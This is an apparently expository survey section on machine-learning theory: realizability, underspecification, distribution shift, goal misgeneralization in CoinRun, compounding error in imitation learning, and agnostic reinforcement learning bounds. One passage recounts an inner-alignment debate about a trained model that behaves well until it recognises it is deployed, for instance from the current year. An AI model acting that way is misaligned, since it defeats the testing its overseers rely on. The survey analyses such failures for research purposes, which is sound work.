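The lower threshold is set by how quickly the generalising circuit forms relative to the memorising one. Slowing the formation of the generalising circuit without changing the architecture roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain raised the threshold tenfold. At 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random initialisation either developed the generalising circuit early or did not develop it during the experiment.

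The upper threshold is less certain, because no run can show that a network will never memorise. Gibson and colleagues inferred a threshold of about 7,000 chains from how long generalisation lasted, which grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By that rule, generalisation lasts nine times as long with 6,000 chains as with 4,000. A second method, based on the fraction of chains the network had memorised, put the threshold near 5,000.

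Two recent theoretical models show a similar pattern. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), documents come from a mixture of topics. Learning the topics takes more data when there are more of them, but learning a general in-context method does not. With enough topics, the general method therefore appears first, and it lasts longer the more topics there are. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

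These thresholds are hard to apply to large language models because nobody knows how to divide the internet into tasks and count them. The direction of some effects may still be the same in these models. Wurgaft and colleagues found that larger networks memorised more. Raventós and colleagues found that greater capacity raised the threshold up to a point, while a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. A developer who enlarges a network and trains it longer may therefore need more varied data so that it still generalises.

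### How a tiny average error can spoil a rare task

In the regression experiments, falling short of the ideal mixture helped with unseen tasks. It can also do great harm on tasks that are in the mixture but rare, and Li and Teng have worked out how much. Let η be the training gap, meaning the network's expected excess log loss over the exact mixture, in bits, added up over the whole sequence. Let w be the prior weight of the task that the network actually faces. They prove that

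total excess log loss on that task ≤ 1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For total squared error, the constant is about 1.10. An exact Bayesian has η = 0, so only the first term remains. If η = 0.01 bits and w = 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), the first term is 20 and the second is 0.01 × 1,048,576, or about 10,486. This training gap is too small to notice, but it makes the guarantee roughly 500 times weaker.

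The second term describes errors that can really occur. For example, a task might always begin with a particular sequence of 20 bits and then continue in a completely predictable way. The mixture might give that opening a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and then predict the continuation almost perfectly. An altered predictor could instead forecast 1/2 for each of the next 10,485 bits after this opening. Each altered forecast adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening occurs in only about one training sequence in a million, so the alteration adds at most 0.01 bits to the expected training loss. On the rare task, however, the predictor is useless for 10,485 steps in a row. Li and Teng prove that for a universal mixture, infinitely many computable tasks allow damage of this order.

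The extra log loss, averaged over tasks weighted by their priors, is at most η, or 0.01 bits. This average is small despite the rare task's loss of about 10,486 bits because that task has only a millionth of the weight. A benchmark that samples tasks in the same proportions as the training data would therefore not reveal the problem.

Most uses of a model fall between these extremes. Suppose no task is more than C times as common in use as in training. Then the extra squared error relative to the ideal predictor for the new mix of tasks is of order log C + Cη. The next table shows the bound for η = 0.01 bits.

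| Largest increase in any task's frequency, C | log₂ C | Cη | Bound on extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10 | 28 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 10,486 | 7,917 |

For moderate shifts, the logarithm is the larger term, and a nearly perfect network does almost as well as an exact Bayesian would. Beyond a factor of about 1,000, the training gap is larger. Even a change of programming language can be a large shift for a network trained on random programs. If the shortest programs in two languages differ in length by up to 10 bits, the bound allows C to be as large as 4¹⁰, or about a million.

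A gap of 0.01 bits over a whole sequence is far smaller than real models achieve. Qwen2.5-7B lost twice that on a single coin flip. With realistic values of η, the worst-case bound is almost uninformative about rare tasks, because it exceeds the largest error possible on sequences of ordinary length. Nor does it imply that a network will fail on them. The construction deliberately puts all the error in one place, and there is no reason to expect gradient descent to do that. The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained deviated from their mixture in a direction that improved their forecasts on new tasks. Developers can't tell these cases apart from the average training loss, so they have to test rare tasks separately.

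Suppose a coding agent must repair a database after an upgrade failed halfway on an obscure system. If only one training sequence in a million resembled this task, the agent could predict such sequences badly with no visible effect on its average loss. However, the relevant frequency is that of all similar tasks, so experience with other failed upgrades may help.

Li and Teng therefore recommend training more on rare tasks that matter. If 1% of training sequences come from a family of such tasks and the training gap stays at 0.01 bits, the two terms for that family fall to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 and 100 × 0.01 = 1, however rare the family was before. Likewise, when fine-tuning mixes new data with old, a larger share of new data strengthens the guarantee for the new tasks and weakens it for the original ones.

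But this requires someone to know in advance which rare tasks will matter. Li and Teng also consider a training objective that doesn't require this knowledge. It penalises the square of each sequence's total log loss, which gives more weight to the sequences with the highest loss. The term η/w then becomes its square root, which would be about 102 instead of 10,486. The comparison isn't exact, because η now measures a gap in the new objective and the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

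## Failures under distribution shift: no correct hypothesis, or too many that fit?

Li and Teng's bound covers tasks that were rare in training, but some conditions are missing from the training data altogether. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. When a network fails after a shift, the failure is a realizability problem only if the network's hypothesis class contains no predictor that works both before and after the shift. Otherwise, the class may contain many predictors that fit the training data equally well, and training may have selected one that fails after the shift.

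### A line and a tie

Suppose a learner can represent only straight lines, and its training data are points on the curve y = x² with x between 0 and 1. The line with the least squared error is y = x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 on that range. At x = 3, it predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9. More data of the same kind won't help, because this is already the best line.

If the training points had come from between 2 and 4, the best line would have been y = 6x − 8.67. "Best in class" is therefore defined only relative to a distribution. The next table gives each line's typical (root-mean-square) error on both ranges and includes a third line fitted to an equal mixture of the two ranges.

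| Training range | Best line | Error on 0 to 1 | Error on 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x − 0.17 | 0.07 | 7.12 |
| 2 to 4 | 6x − 8.67 | 6.17 | 0.30 |
| Both | 3.76x − 1.75 | 0.83 | 1.34 |

Suppose a learner predicts y with a·x₁ + b·x₂, and the truth is y = x₁. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so every pair of weights with a + b = 1 fits perfectly, including the true pair, a = 1 and b = 0. If the features differ in use, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the learner predicts y = a, which could be any number.

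The value of a that gradient descent finds depends on the starting weights. Because the features are equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference a − b never changes. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the learner then predicts 0.7 instead of 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. More examples with equal features would not correct this error, but a single example with that input and y = 1 would leave the true pair as the only perfect fit.

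### A test for telling them apart

These examples suggest a test. If unlimited data of the same kind as the training data would fix a failure, the learner had too few examples. If it would not, the next step is to consider training on a mixture of the original data and data from deployment. If this produces a predictor that does well on both, the problem was underspecification, meaning that the class contained a good predictor but the original data did not single it out. If no predictor in the class does well on both, the learner is misspecified. Training on the deployment data alone would be a misleading test because a misspecified learner can also do well there, as the line fitted to the range from 2 to 4 does.

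The test can also mislead because gradient descent may fail to find a good predictor in the class, as it does with large parities. The right answer for a given input can also change between training and use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had put around suspicious ones. In such training data, an unmarked lesion is less likely to be cancer, because a doctor has seen it and left it unmarked. In use, no doctor has looked yet, so the same picture is more likely to show cancer. No rule is right in both settings, however large the class, unless the network can tell which setting it is in.

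Enlarging a hypothesis class can turn misspecification into underspecification. If the learner of y = x² can also represent quadratic curves, three exact points between 0 and 1 identify the right one. But if it can represent every continuous curve, one of them follows x² up to 1 and is flat after that, and no amount of data between 0 and 1 can rule that curve out. A large neural network is closer to this learner than to the one limited to lines, so its prediction at x = 3 depends on which of the fitting curves training produces.

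### Identical training, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues first show underspecification in a standard model of epidemics, using data simulated from the same model, so the problem is realizable by construction. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Infections initially grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 1.25 with D = 1 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, but infections peak at about 2% of the population in the first case and about 53% in the second. When the researchers fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

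They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all from the same pretrained weights. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

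| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Every copy used the same hypothesis class, training data and training method, so this variation is direct evidence of underspecification.

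But it accounts for only a small part of the failure. The copies differed by a few points on pixelated images, while their average accuracy fell by 56 points. That shared loss could come from misspecification or from a preference that all the copies share, and changing the seed can't show which. BiT's score shows that pixelated images still contain enough information for much better accuracy, though BiT is a different network with far more training data.

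D'Amour and colleagues found variation in language models too. They pretrained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. Each of the 100 models produced ratings that correlated with people's ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then had each model compare a sentence about a professional, such as a doctor, with the same sentence about a woman and the same sentence about a man. Across professions, the correlation between the difference in these two ratings and the actual share of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. The ordinary test did not reveal how much a model relied on gender.

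### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent after a shift but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one in training. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

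*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, not any attempt to get the coin.

Training on more levels of the same kind would not have helped, because running to the end and getting the coin earn the same reward in all of them. But in a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position over just the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to get the coin wherever it was placed. The network could therefore represent the intended behaviour, and the original failure was due to underspecification.

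Deployment data can help even without rewards. *CoinRun* also tested an agent that kept learning in the changed levels but received no reward information there. It turned back for a missed coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

### Why exact Bayesian averaging can do worse

The nearly exact Bayesian networks described earlier did worse than a single network on heavily corrupted images, even though a Bayesian learner keeps every weight setting that fits the data instead of settling on one. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain why in a follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, where the Bayesian average was right on 44% of the most heavily pixelated images and a single trained network on 69%. On ordinary images, the Bayesian average was more than five points better.

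Their simplest example is a set of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The network multiplies the weights attached to those pixels by zero, so the training data don't affect these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens a corner pixel after training, each network sampled from the posterior multiplies that pixel's value by a random weight. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the unused ones towards zero, so a single trained network mostly ignores the corners.

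These random effects don't necessarily cancel when the Bayesian learner averages its networks. A ReLU unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input is a random weight from a standard normal distribution, the unit's average output is about 0.4, even though the average weight is zero.

The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs is always zero in training. With two equal features, that combination is x₁ − x₂, and the data can't determine its weight. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the class contains a reasonable solution in their experiments, since the single network finds one. Misspecification is therefore not the cause. They improved the Bayesian networks with a prior that keeps weights small in directions the training data don't cover. Using it means assuming that those directions are irrelevant, which is sensible for the corners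 of an image but could be wrong elsewhere.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

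They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. The fine-tuning data included two force values from each test orbit, so the network only had to work out how the force varied along the rest of the orbit. They used a program to search for a formula that summarised the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

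Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on move sequences almost always proposed legal moves. But when fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. A network that processes the whole game again before each prediction can propose legal moves without tracking the parts of the board that don't affect which moves are legal next.

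In a small test, three general-purpose models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the coordinates of five orbits and 2% of the force values, but were not told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. All three surely had Newton's law in their training data, so the difficulty was in recognising that it applied.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit model's failure to its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, which made distances, and hence forces, hard to compute.

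Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the coordinates themselves and added noise to the inputs to keep errors from building up. They then checked which quantities they could read from the transformers' internal activity with a linear formula, where a score of 1 would be a perfect reading.

| Positions the network can see | Score for force | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
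| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 positions appears to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have. A network given only two positions computes the force, as Newton would. Fitting an ellipse gives better forecasts because averaging over many points reduces the effect of noise.

This makes the case different from the one with two equal features. A network that sees 100 positions could presumably ignore 98 of them and compute the force, so the Newtonian method is probably in its class. But training on noisy data favours the ellipse over the Newtonian method, and more orbits of the same kind would only increase that advantage.

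Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism will cope better with unfamiliar situations. They did not test this, and their own Newtonian network would probably fail if the sun were heavier. Every sun in their data had the same mass, and two successive positions show a planet's location and speed, but not how strongly the sun pulls it. Learning the mechanism helps only with changes that the learned version covers.

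### Two meanings of realizability

In 2021, two researchers disagreed about whether realizability is relevant to failures like these. They were commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that presented Michael Cohen's scheme for imitating a person safely. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective its developers trained it on.

One of the researchers proposed a way to apply the scheme to deep learning. Developers would train a network on a huge variety of synthetic worlds, drawn from a prior that favours simple ones, and reward it for predicting correctly or asking for help when unsure. If the network almost never made a bad prediction in these worlds, it would be very unlikely to make one in the real world, provided realizability held.

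The critic, who had helped to coin the term "inner alignment", replied that realizability hardly helps. The class may contain a correct model, but training can still find a deceptive one that behaves well until it recognises that it has been deployed. The proposer answered that the model could not recognise deployment, because the real world would be one more draw from the same prior. The critic thought that no competitive system could be kept so ignorant, since any text from the internet would reveal facts such as the current year.

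The critic and the proposer meant different things by realizability. The critic meant only that the truth has some positive prior weight. The example of the two equal features meets this definition, since the true weights are in the class, but the learner still fails. The proposer meant that one can treat the real world as a random draw from the training prior. Under that definition there is no distribution shift, so good average performance in training carries over to deployment. If a network gets through 10,000 random worlds without a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in the next world is at most about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The critic agreed that realizability in this second sense was the difficulty, but doubted that it would hold in practice.

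The prior weight of the real world connects the two definitions. Call this weight w, and let η now be the chance that the network causes a catastrophe in a world drawn at random from the prior. As with Li and Teng's rare tasks, a small average can hide a much larger risk, but only up to a limit:

chance of catastrophe in the real world ≤ η / w.

If w is 1/1000 and η is one in a million, the real risk is at most one in a thousand. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, η would have to be below about 10⁻³² to guarantee a risk under 1%, and no amount of testing could establish that. Any positive weight is therefore enough in principle, but the guarantee is useful only if the weight isn't tiny. The critic was right that having the truth in the class doesn't settle the matter, though a strong enough form of realizability would, as the proposer claimed.

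The 1/w appears because the network commits to one way of predicting. Another reply under the post makes the same point about a learner that always follows its most probable hypothesis. Suppose it starts with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about a series of yes/no questions, and each of the 999 false ones is wrong about a different question. In the worst case, the learner always follows one that is about to fail, and makes 999 mistakes. A majority vote among any 1,000 hypotheses that include the truth makes at most nine mistakes, because each one eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. The reply's writer considered such an unlucky sequence preposterous in the real world.

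### Keeping track of the alternatives

Cohen's scheme, in which an agent asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree, is one response to underspecification. With the two equal features, all the perfect fits predict 1 when both features are 1, but they disagree when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. A learner that kept them all could use their disagreement to detect its uncertainty, whereas ordinary networks often make confident predictions from just one of the patterns that fit. This is partly why the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is interested in Bayesian methods for safer AI.

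Asking for help can be expensive. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* sketched an algorithm for yes/no predictions that discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ and assumes that malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε. It answers yes only if the hypotheses predicting yes outweigh those predicting no by more than ε, or if none predict no. The rule for answering no is the same in reverse, and otherwise it asks a person. Malign hypotheses can't then change an answer. The number of questions is roughly

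log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 1% and δ is one in a million, the second term is 10,000. Another commenter thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, in which case the algorithm would ask for help almost indefinitely. The algorithm also assumes that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so it needs realizability with a known minimum weight.

However, a learner can act on whatever its plausible hypotheses have in common, even if they disagree on other things. For example, someone who picks a random building may give each possible floor plan a probability below one in a million and still be almost certain that the building has a door.

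Sceptics doubt that Bayesian methods would supply the right alternatives. A Bayesian learner whose prior favours the same patterns as a neural network would give most of its weight to the same misleading ones. If a different prior would do better, developers could build the same bias into ordinary training. Training several networks separately and combining them in an ensemble also supplies alternatives and takes less computation. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, ensembles of ten performed better than the Bayesian networks under most corruptions. But networks trained in the same way tend to make similar mistakes.

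D'Amour and colleagues found that two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 16% of ordinary images, so disagreement between copies is a useful warning. But the copies agreed on the other 49% of ObjectNet images, and each was right on only about 26%. They therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the images, and comparing them would not have detected those errors.

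## From good predictions to good actions

D'Amour and colleagues chose the images on which they tested their networks, whereas an agent's actions affect what it observes next. A single mistake by an agent can therefore cause a distribution shift.

An agent's decisions also determine which of its errors matter. Suppose a coding agent scores 1,000 possible edits from 0 to 1. It correctly gives 999 of them a score of 0.5, but gives the last one a score of 1 when it is worth 0. The average error is only 0.001, yet the agent will always choose the worthless edit. As *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) notes, supervised learning often succeeds when errors are small on average, but a learner that has to find the best action needs them to be small for every action.

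### How mistakes compound

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to copy an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning on recordings of the expert. Pretraining a language model is behaviour cloning with human writers as the experts.

Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters, and each step of a task has a cost of at most 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell that over T steps the imitator's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT². The bound grows with T² because the imitator has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations in which it keeps failing for up to T steps.

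When ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound εT² is 100. The total cost of 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this cap by writing the bound as the smaller of T and εT². The actual cost depends on whether the imitator can recover from mistakes, as these figures for ε = 0.01 show.

| Steps | Cost if each mistake spoils one step | Cost if the first mistake spoils all later steps | Bound |
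|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

Ross and Bagnell's successor method, DAgger, lets the imitator act, asks the expert what it would have done in the situations that arose, and retrains on all the data so far. If the imitator's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake at a cost of 1, the bound for 100 steps and an error rate of 1% falls from 100 to 1. But Ross and colleagues note that u can be as large as T. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, for example, even an expert that takes over can't rescue the task.

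Compounding error is one reason to train language-model agents on their own attempts. Human text contains few examples of a model debugging its own half-finished code. Developers usually have no expert to correct every step, so they run the agent many times on tasks with an automatic check, such as a test suite, and reinforce the choices that led to success. The agent then practices recovering from its own mistakes.

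### When longer tasks are not harder to imitate

Compounding error is closely connected to realizability. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that behaviour cloning with log loss need not get worse as tasks get longer, provided the expert's policy is in the learner's class and the total reward stays within a fixed range.

The argument is simplest when the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and 10,000 demonstrations. A candidate that departs from the expert in 1% of episodes would fail to match about 100 of the demonstrations. With 95% probability, every candidate that matches all the demonstrations departs from the expert in at most 0.1% of episodes. This holds whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand, because the argument treats the whole episode as one example. The result is consistent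 with the table, which holds the error rate per step fixed, whereas here that rate falls as episodes get longer.

Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. With the reward range held fixed, the gap between the imitator's reward and the expert's did not grow as episodes got longer.

If the expert's policy is outside the class, every candidate differs from it somewhere, and the one with the lowest log loss may not act best. Suppose each prompt has a single correct answer of 1,000 tokens. Model A gives every correct token a probability of 1 on 99% of prompts, but only 1/4 on the rest. Model B gives every correct token a probability of 0.995 on all prompts. The average log loss is 0.02 bits per token for A and 0.007 for B, so minimising log loss selects B however much data there is. This satisfies the best-in-class guarantee, but B is the worse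 agent because it answers fewer than 1% of prompts without error, while A answers 99%.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how large this effect can be. It measures a model's error as the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole sequences and the true one. The unsquared distance limits how far the two can differ in average quality, for any quality score between 0 and 1. For sequences of H tokens, training on log loss can produce a model whose squared distance is about H times that of the best model in the class. If the best model's unsquared distance is 0.01 and H is 1,000, the trained model's could be about 0.32.

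With enough data, a learner can avoid the factor of H, but the known method compares models on whole sequences and is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that minimises a sum of per-token losses incurs this factor in the worst case. For a simple class of linear models, no efficient algorithm can do much better if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. However, in their worst case for token-by-token methods, the best model's squared distance is only 2⁻ᴴ, so even H times that is negligible for long sequences. They leave open whether larger misspecification can force the same factor on all such methods.

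### A small error in the values

An agent that learns from rewards has no expert to copy. It often learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each situation and action. Small errors in this function do limited harm once the agent has it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound that Singh and Yee proved in 1994. If an estimate of the best achievable values is never off by more than ε, an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value loses at most

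2γε / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 198ε.

Finding such an estimate can be much harder. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses a tree in which an agent makes a series of two-way choices and only one of the final states has a reward. Each state's features are a list of d random numbers. When d is large, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so at each level some linear function of the features is close to 1 for the state on the rewarded path and close to 0 for the others. A linear value function can then be nearly right everywhere, but the agent can't tell from the features which path has the reward.

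Their theorem concerns environments with two actions and H steps, in which a linear function approximates the values of every policy to within δ. In some of these, any algorithm that has a 90% chance of finding a policy within 1/2 of the best needs a number of attempts of at least the order of

min(number of states, 2ᴴ, exp(dδ²/16)).

With 50 steps, an error of 0.1 and about 55,000 features, this is about 10¹⁵ attempts, even if the agent knows where every action leads. If the values were exactly linear, the number of attempts needed in a deterministic environment would grow only polynomially with the number of features and steps. A small departure from realizability can therefore make learning exponentially harder.

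*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) showed, in response, that efficient learning is possible if the agent accepts a policy further from the best one. According to *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023), an agent with a simulator can get within the order of δ√d of the best policy using a number of samples polynomial in d/δ. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, δ√d is 0.1, which is a useful guarantee if total reward lies between 0 and 1. With the 55,000 features and error of 0.1 above, δ√d is about 23, which guarantees nothing on that scale. The harm a small misspecification can do therefore depends on its size relative to 1/√d.

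Realizability isn't always enough to make a good policy easy to find, either. Du and colleagues show that even if a linear rule picks the best action in every state by a clear margin, finding a good policy can take on the order of min(2ᴴ, 2ᵈ) attempts, where H is the number of steps in each attempt and d is the number of features the rule uses. The same problem would be easy if the agent could learn from an expert's demonstrations.

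### Competing with the best policy in a class

For agents, the closest equivalent of a best-in-class guarantee is agnostic reinforcement learning. The goal is to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best in some class Π, even if Π doesn't contain the best possible policy.

Like AIXI, an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so each attempt tests only the policies that would have acted the same way. If an agent chooses randomly between two actions at each of 50 steps, it matches a given policy throughout on average only once in 2⁵⁰ attempts.

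Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, identify a property of the class, the spanning capacity C, that determines how hard this is when the learner has a simulator it can restart from any state. C is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π can reach between them at any one step, in any deterministic environment. If p is the allowed chance of failure, the number of samples needed in the worst case lies, up to constant factors, between

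C · log(1/p) / ε² and H · C · log(|Π|/p) / ε².

For example, the class of policies that take action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else may be enormous, but its C is only H + 1, because each policy can leave the common path at only one point. But C can be exponentially large for linear policies, and for any neural network that can represent them.

Without a simulator, a small C isn't enough for efficient learning. Jia and colleagues construct a policy class that takes far more attempts to learn than any polynomial in C and H. They prove that learning is efficient if a class with small C also has a "sunflower" structure, which roughly means that each policy behaves like one of a few core policies except at a small number of states.

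Restarts can replace some of these assumptions about the class. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, study two kinds. One lets the learner return to any state it has already seen, and the other lets it start from a distribution that covers the states its policies might reach. With only one kind, the learner can still need exponentially many samples. They prove that, even if the class doesn't contain the best policy, both together are enough in block environments, which have few hidden states, no two of which produce the same observation. The number of samples is then polynomial in the numbers of hidden states, actions and steps, in 1/ε and log |Π|, and in a measure of how well the starting distribution covers the environment.

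Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) give another positive result in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the policy class is convex and, roughly, that a policy is close to the best in the class if no small step towards another policy in the class improves it. The policies that a network of fixed size can represent generally don't form a convex class, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to agents built from networks.

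### Learning from another policy's data

Agents often learn from data that an earlier version or a person collected. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can amplify misspecification. They assume that the right answer for each input stays the same, that no input is more than C times as common in use as in training, and that some predictor in the class is within ε of the truth on every input. The predictor that best fits n training examples then has a squared error in use of at most the order of

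C · ε² + C · log(|F|/p) / n,

where |F| is the number of predictors and p is the allowed chance of failure. More data remove the second term but not the first.

For example, suppose predictor A is off by 0.1 everywhere, while predictor B is exactly right on 96% of the training data and off by 0.49 on the other 4%. Training selects B because its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.0096 against 0.01. If the agent's actions then lead only to situations from that 4%, B's squared error rises to 0.24, 25 times its training average, while A's stays at 0.01.

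Amortila and colleagues avoid the factor of C by comparing two predictors only where they disagree by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, A and B are compared only on the 4% of inputs where B fails, and A is more accurate there. The method can be used without knowing what data the agent will encounter, but it has to compare each candidate with every other, which would be hard to do exactly for a large network. It also relies on some predictor in the class being nearly right everywhere. If the class contained only B, no method restricted to that class could do better than B.

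### Why agents learn anyway

Agents built from neural networks do much better than these worst cases suggest. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman Go players, and learning some Atari games took millions of samples, far fewer than 10¹⁵. Language-model agents now complete software tasks that take hundreds of steps. If a task had 500 steps and any mistake caused failure, an agent that got each step right 99% of the time would succeed in 0.7% of attempts. Agents that regularly finish such tasks must make fewer serious mistakes than this or repair them, for example by running a test and fixing what failed.

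Du and colleagues point out that their tree is hard to search with almost any choice of features. But the tree is unusual because nothing in it indicates where the reward is. Real tasks often provide some help in finding the reward, and even simple kinds of help make a large difference in a tree with 50 choices.

| Help available | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| None | Up to about 10¹⁵ |
| Feedback after each choice | At most 51 |
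| Starting points along the right path, used from the end backwards | At most 100 |
| A pretrained policy that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time | About 190 on average |

A coding agent may have all three kinds of help. Compilers and tests give feedback before the agent finishes the task, developers can restore a saved copy of the project, and pretraining makes sensible actions likely from the start. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) identifies the pretrained model's coverage as essential to efficient exploration. Coverage is roughly how much probability the model already gives to good answers.

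Pretraining alone becomes less useful as tasks get longer. With 500 choices, a policy that is right 90% of the time at each would need about 10²³ attempts to get them all right, while one that is right 99% of the time would need about 150. These explanations support the view that agents can do well without a true model of the world, but they depend on helpful features of the task that low regret on prediction doesn't guarantee.

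### What a capable agent must know about its world

So far the question has been whether an agent with an imperfect model can act well. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reverse the question and ask what an agent that acts well must know. People use "world model" in many senses, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, but here it means an estimate of the transition probabilities, the chances of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state.

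The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. Then anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

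√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

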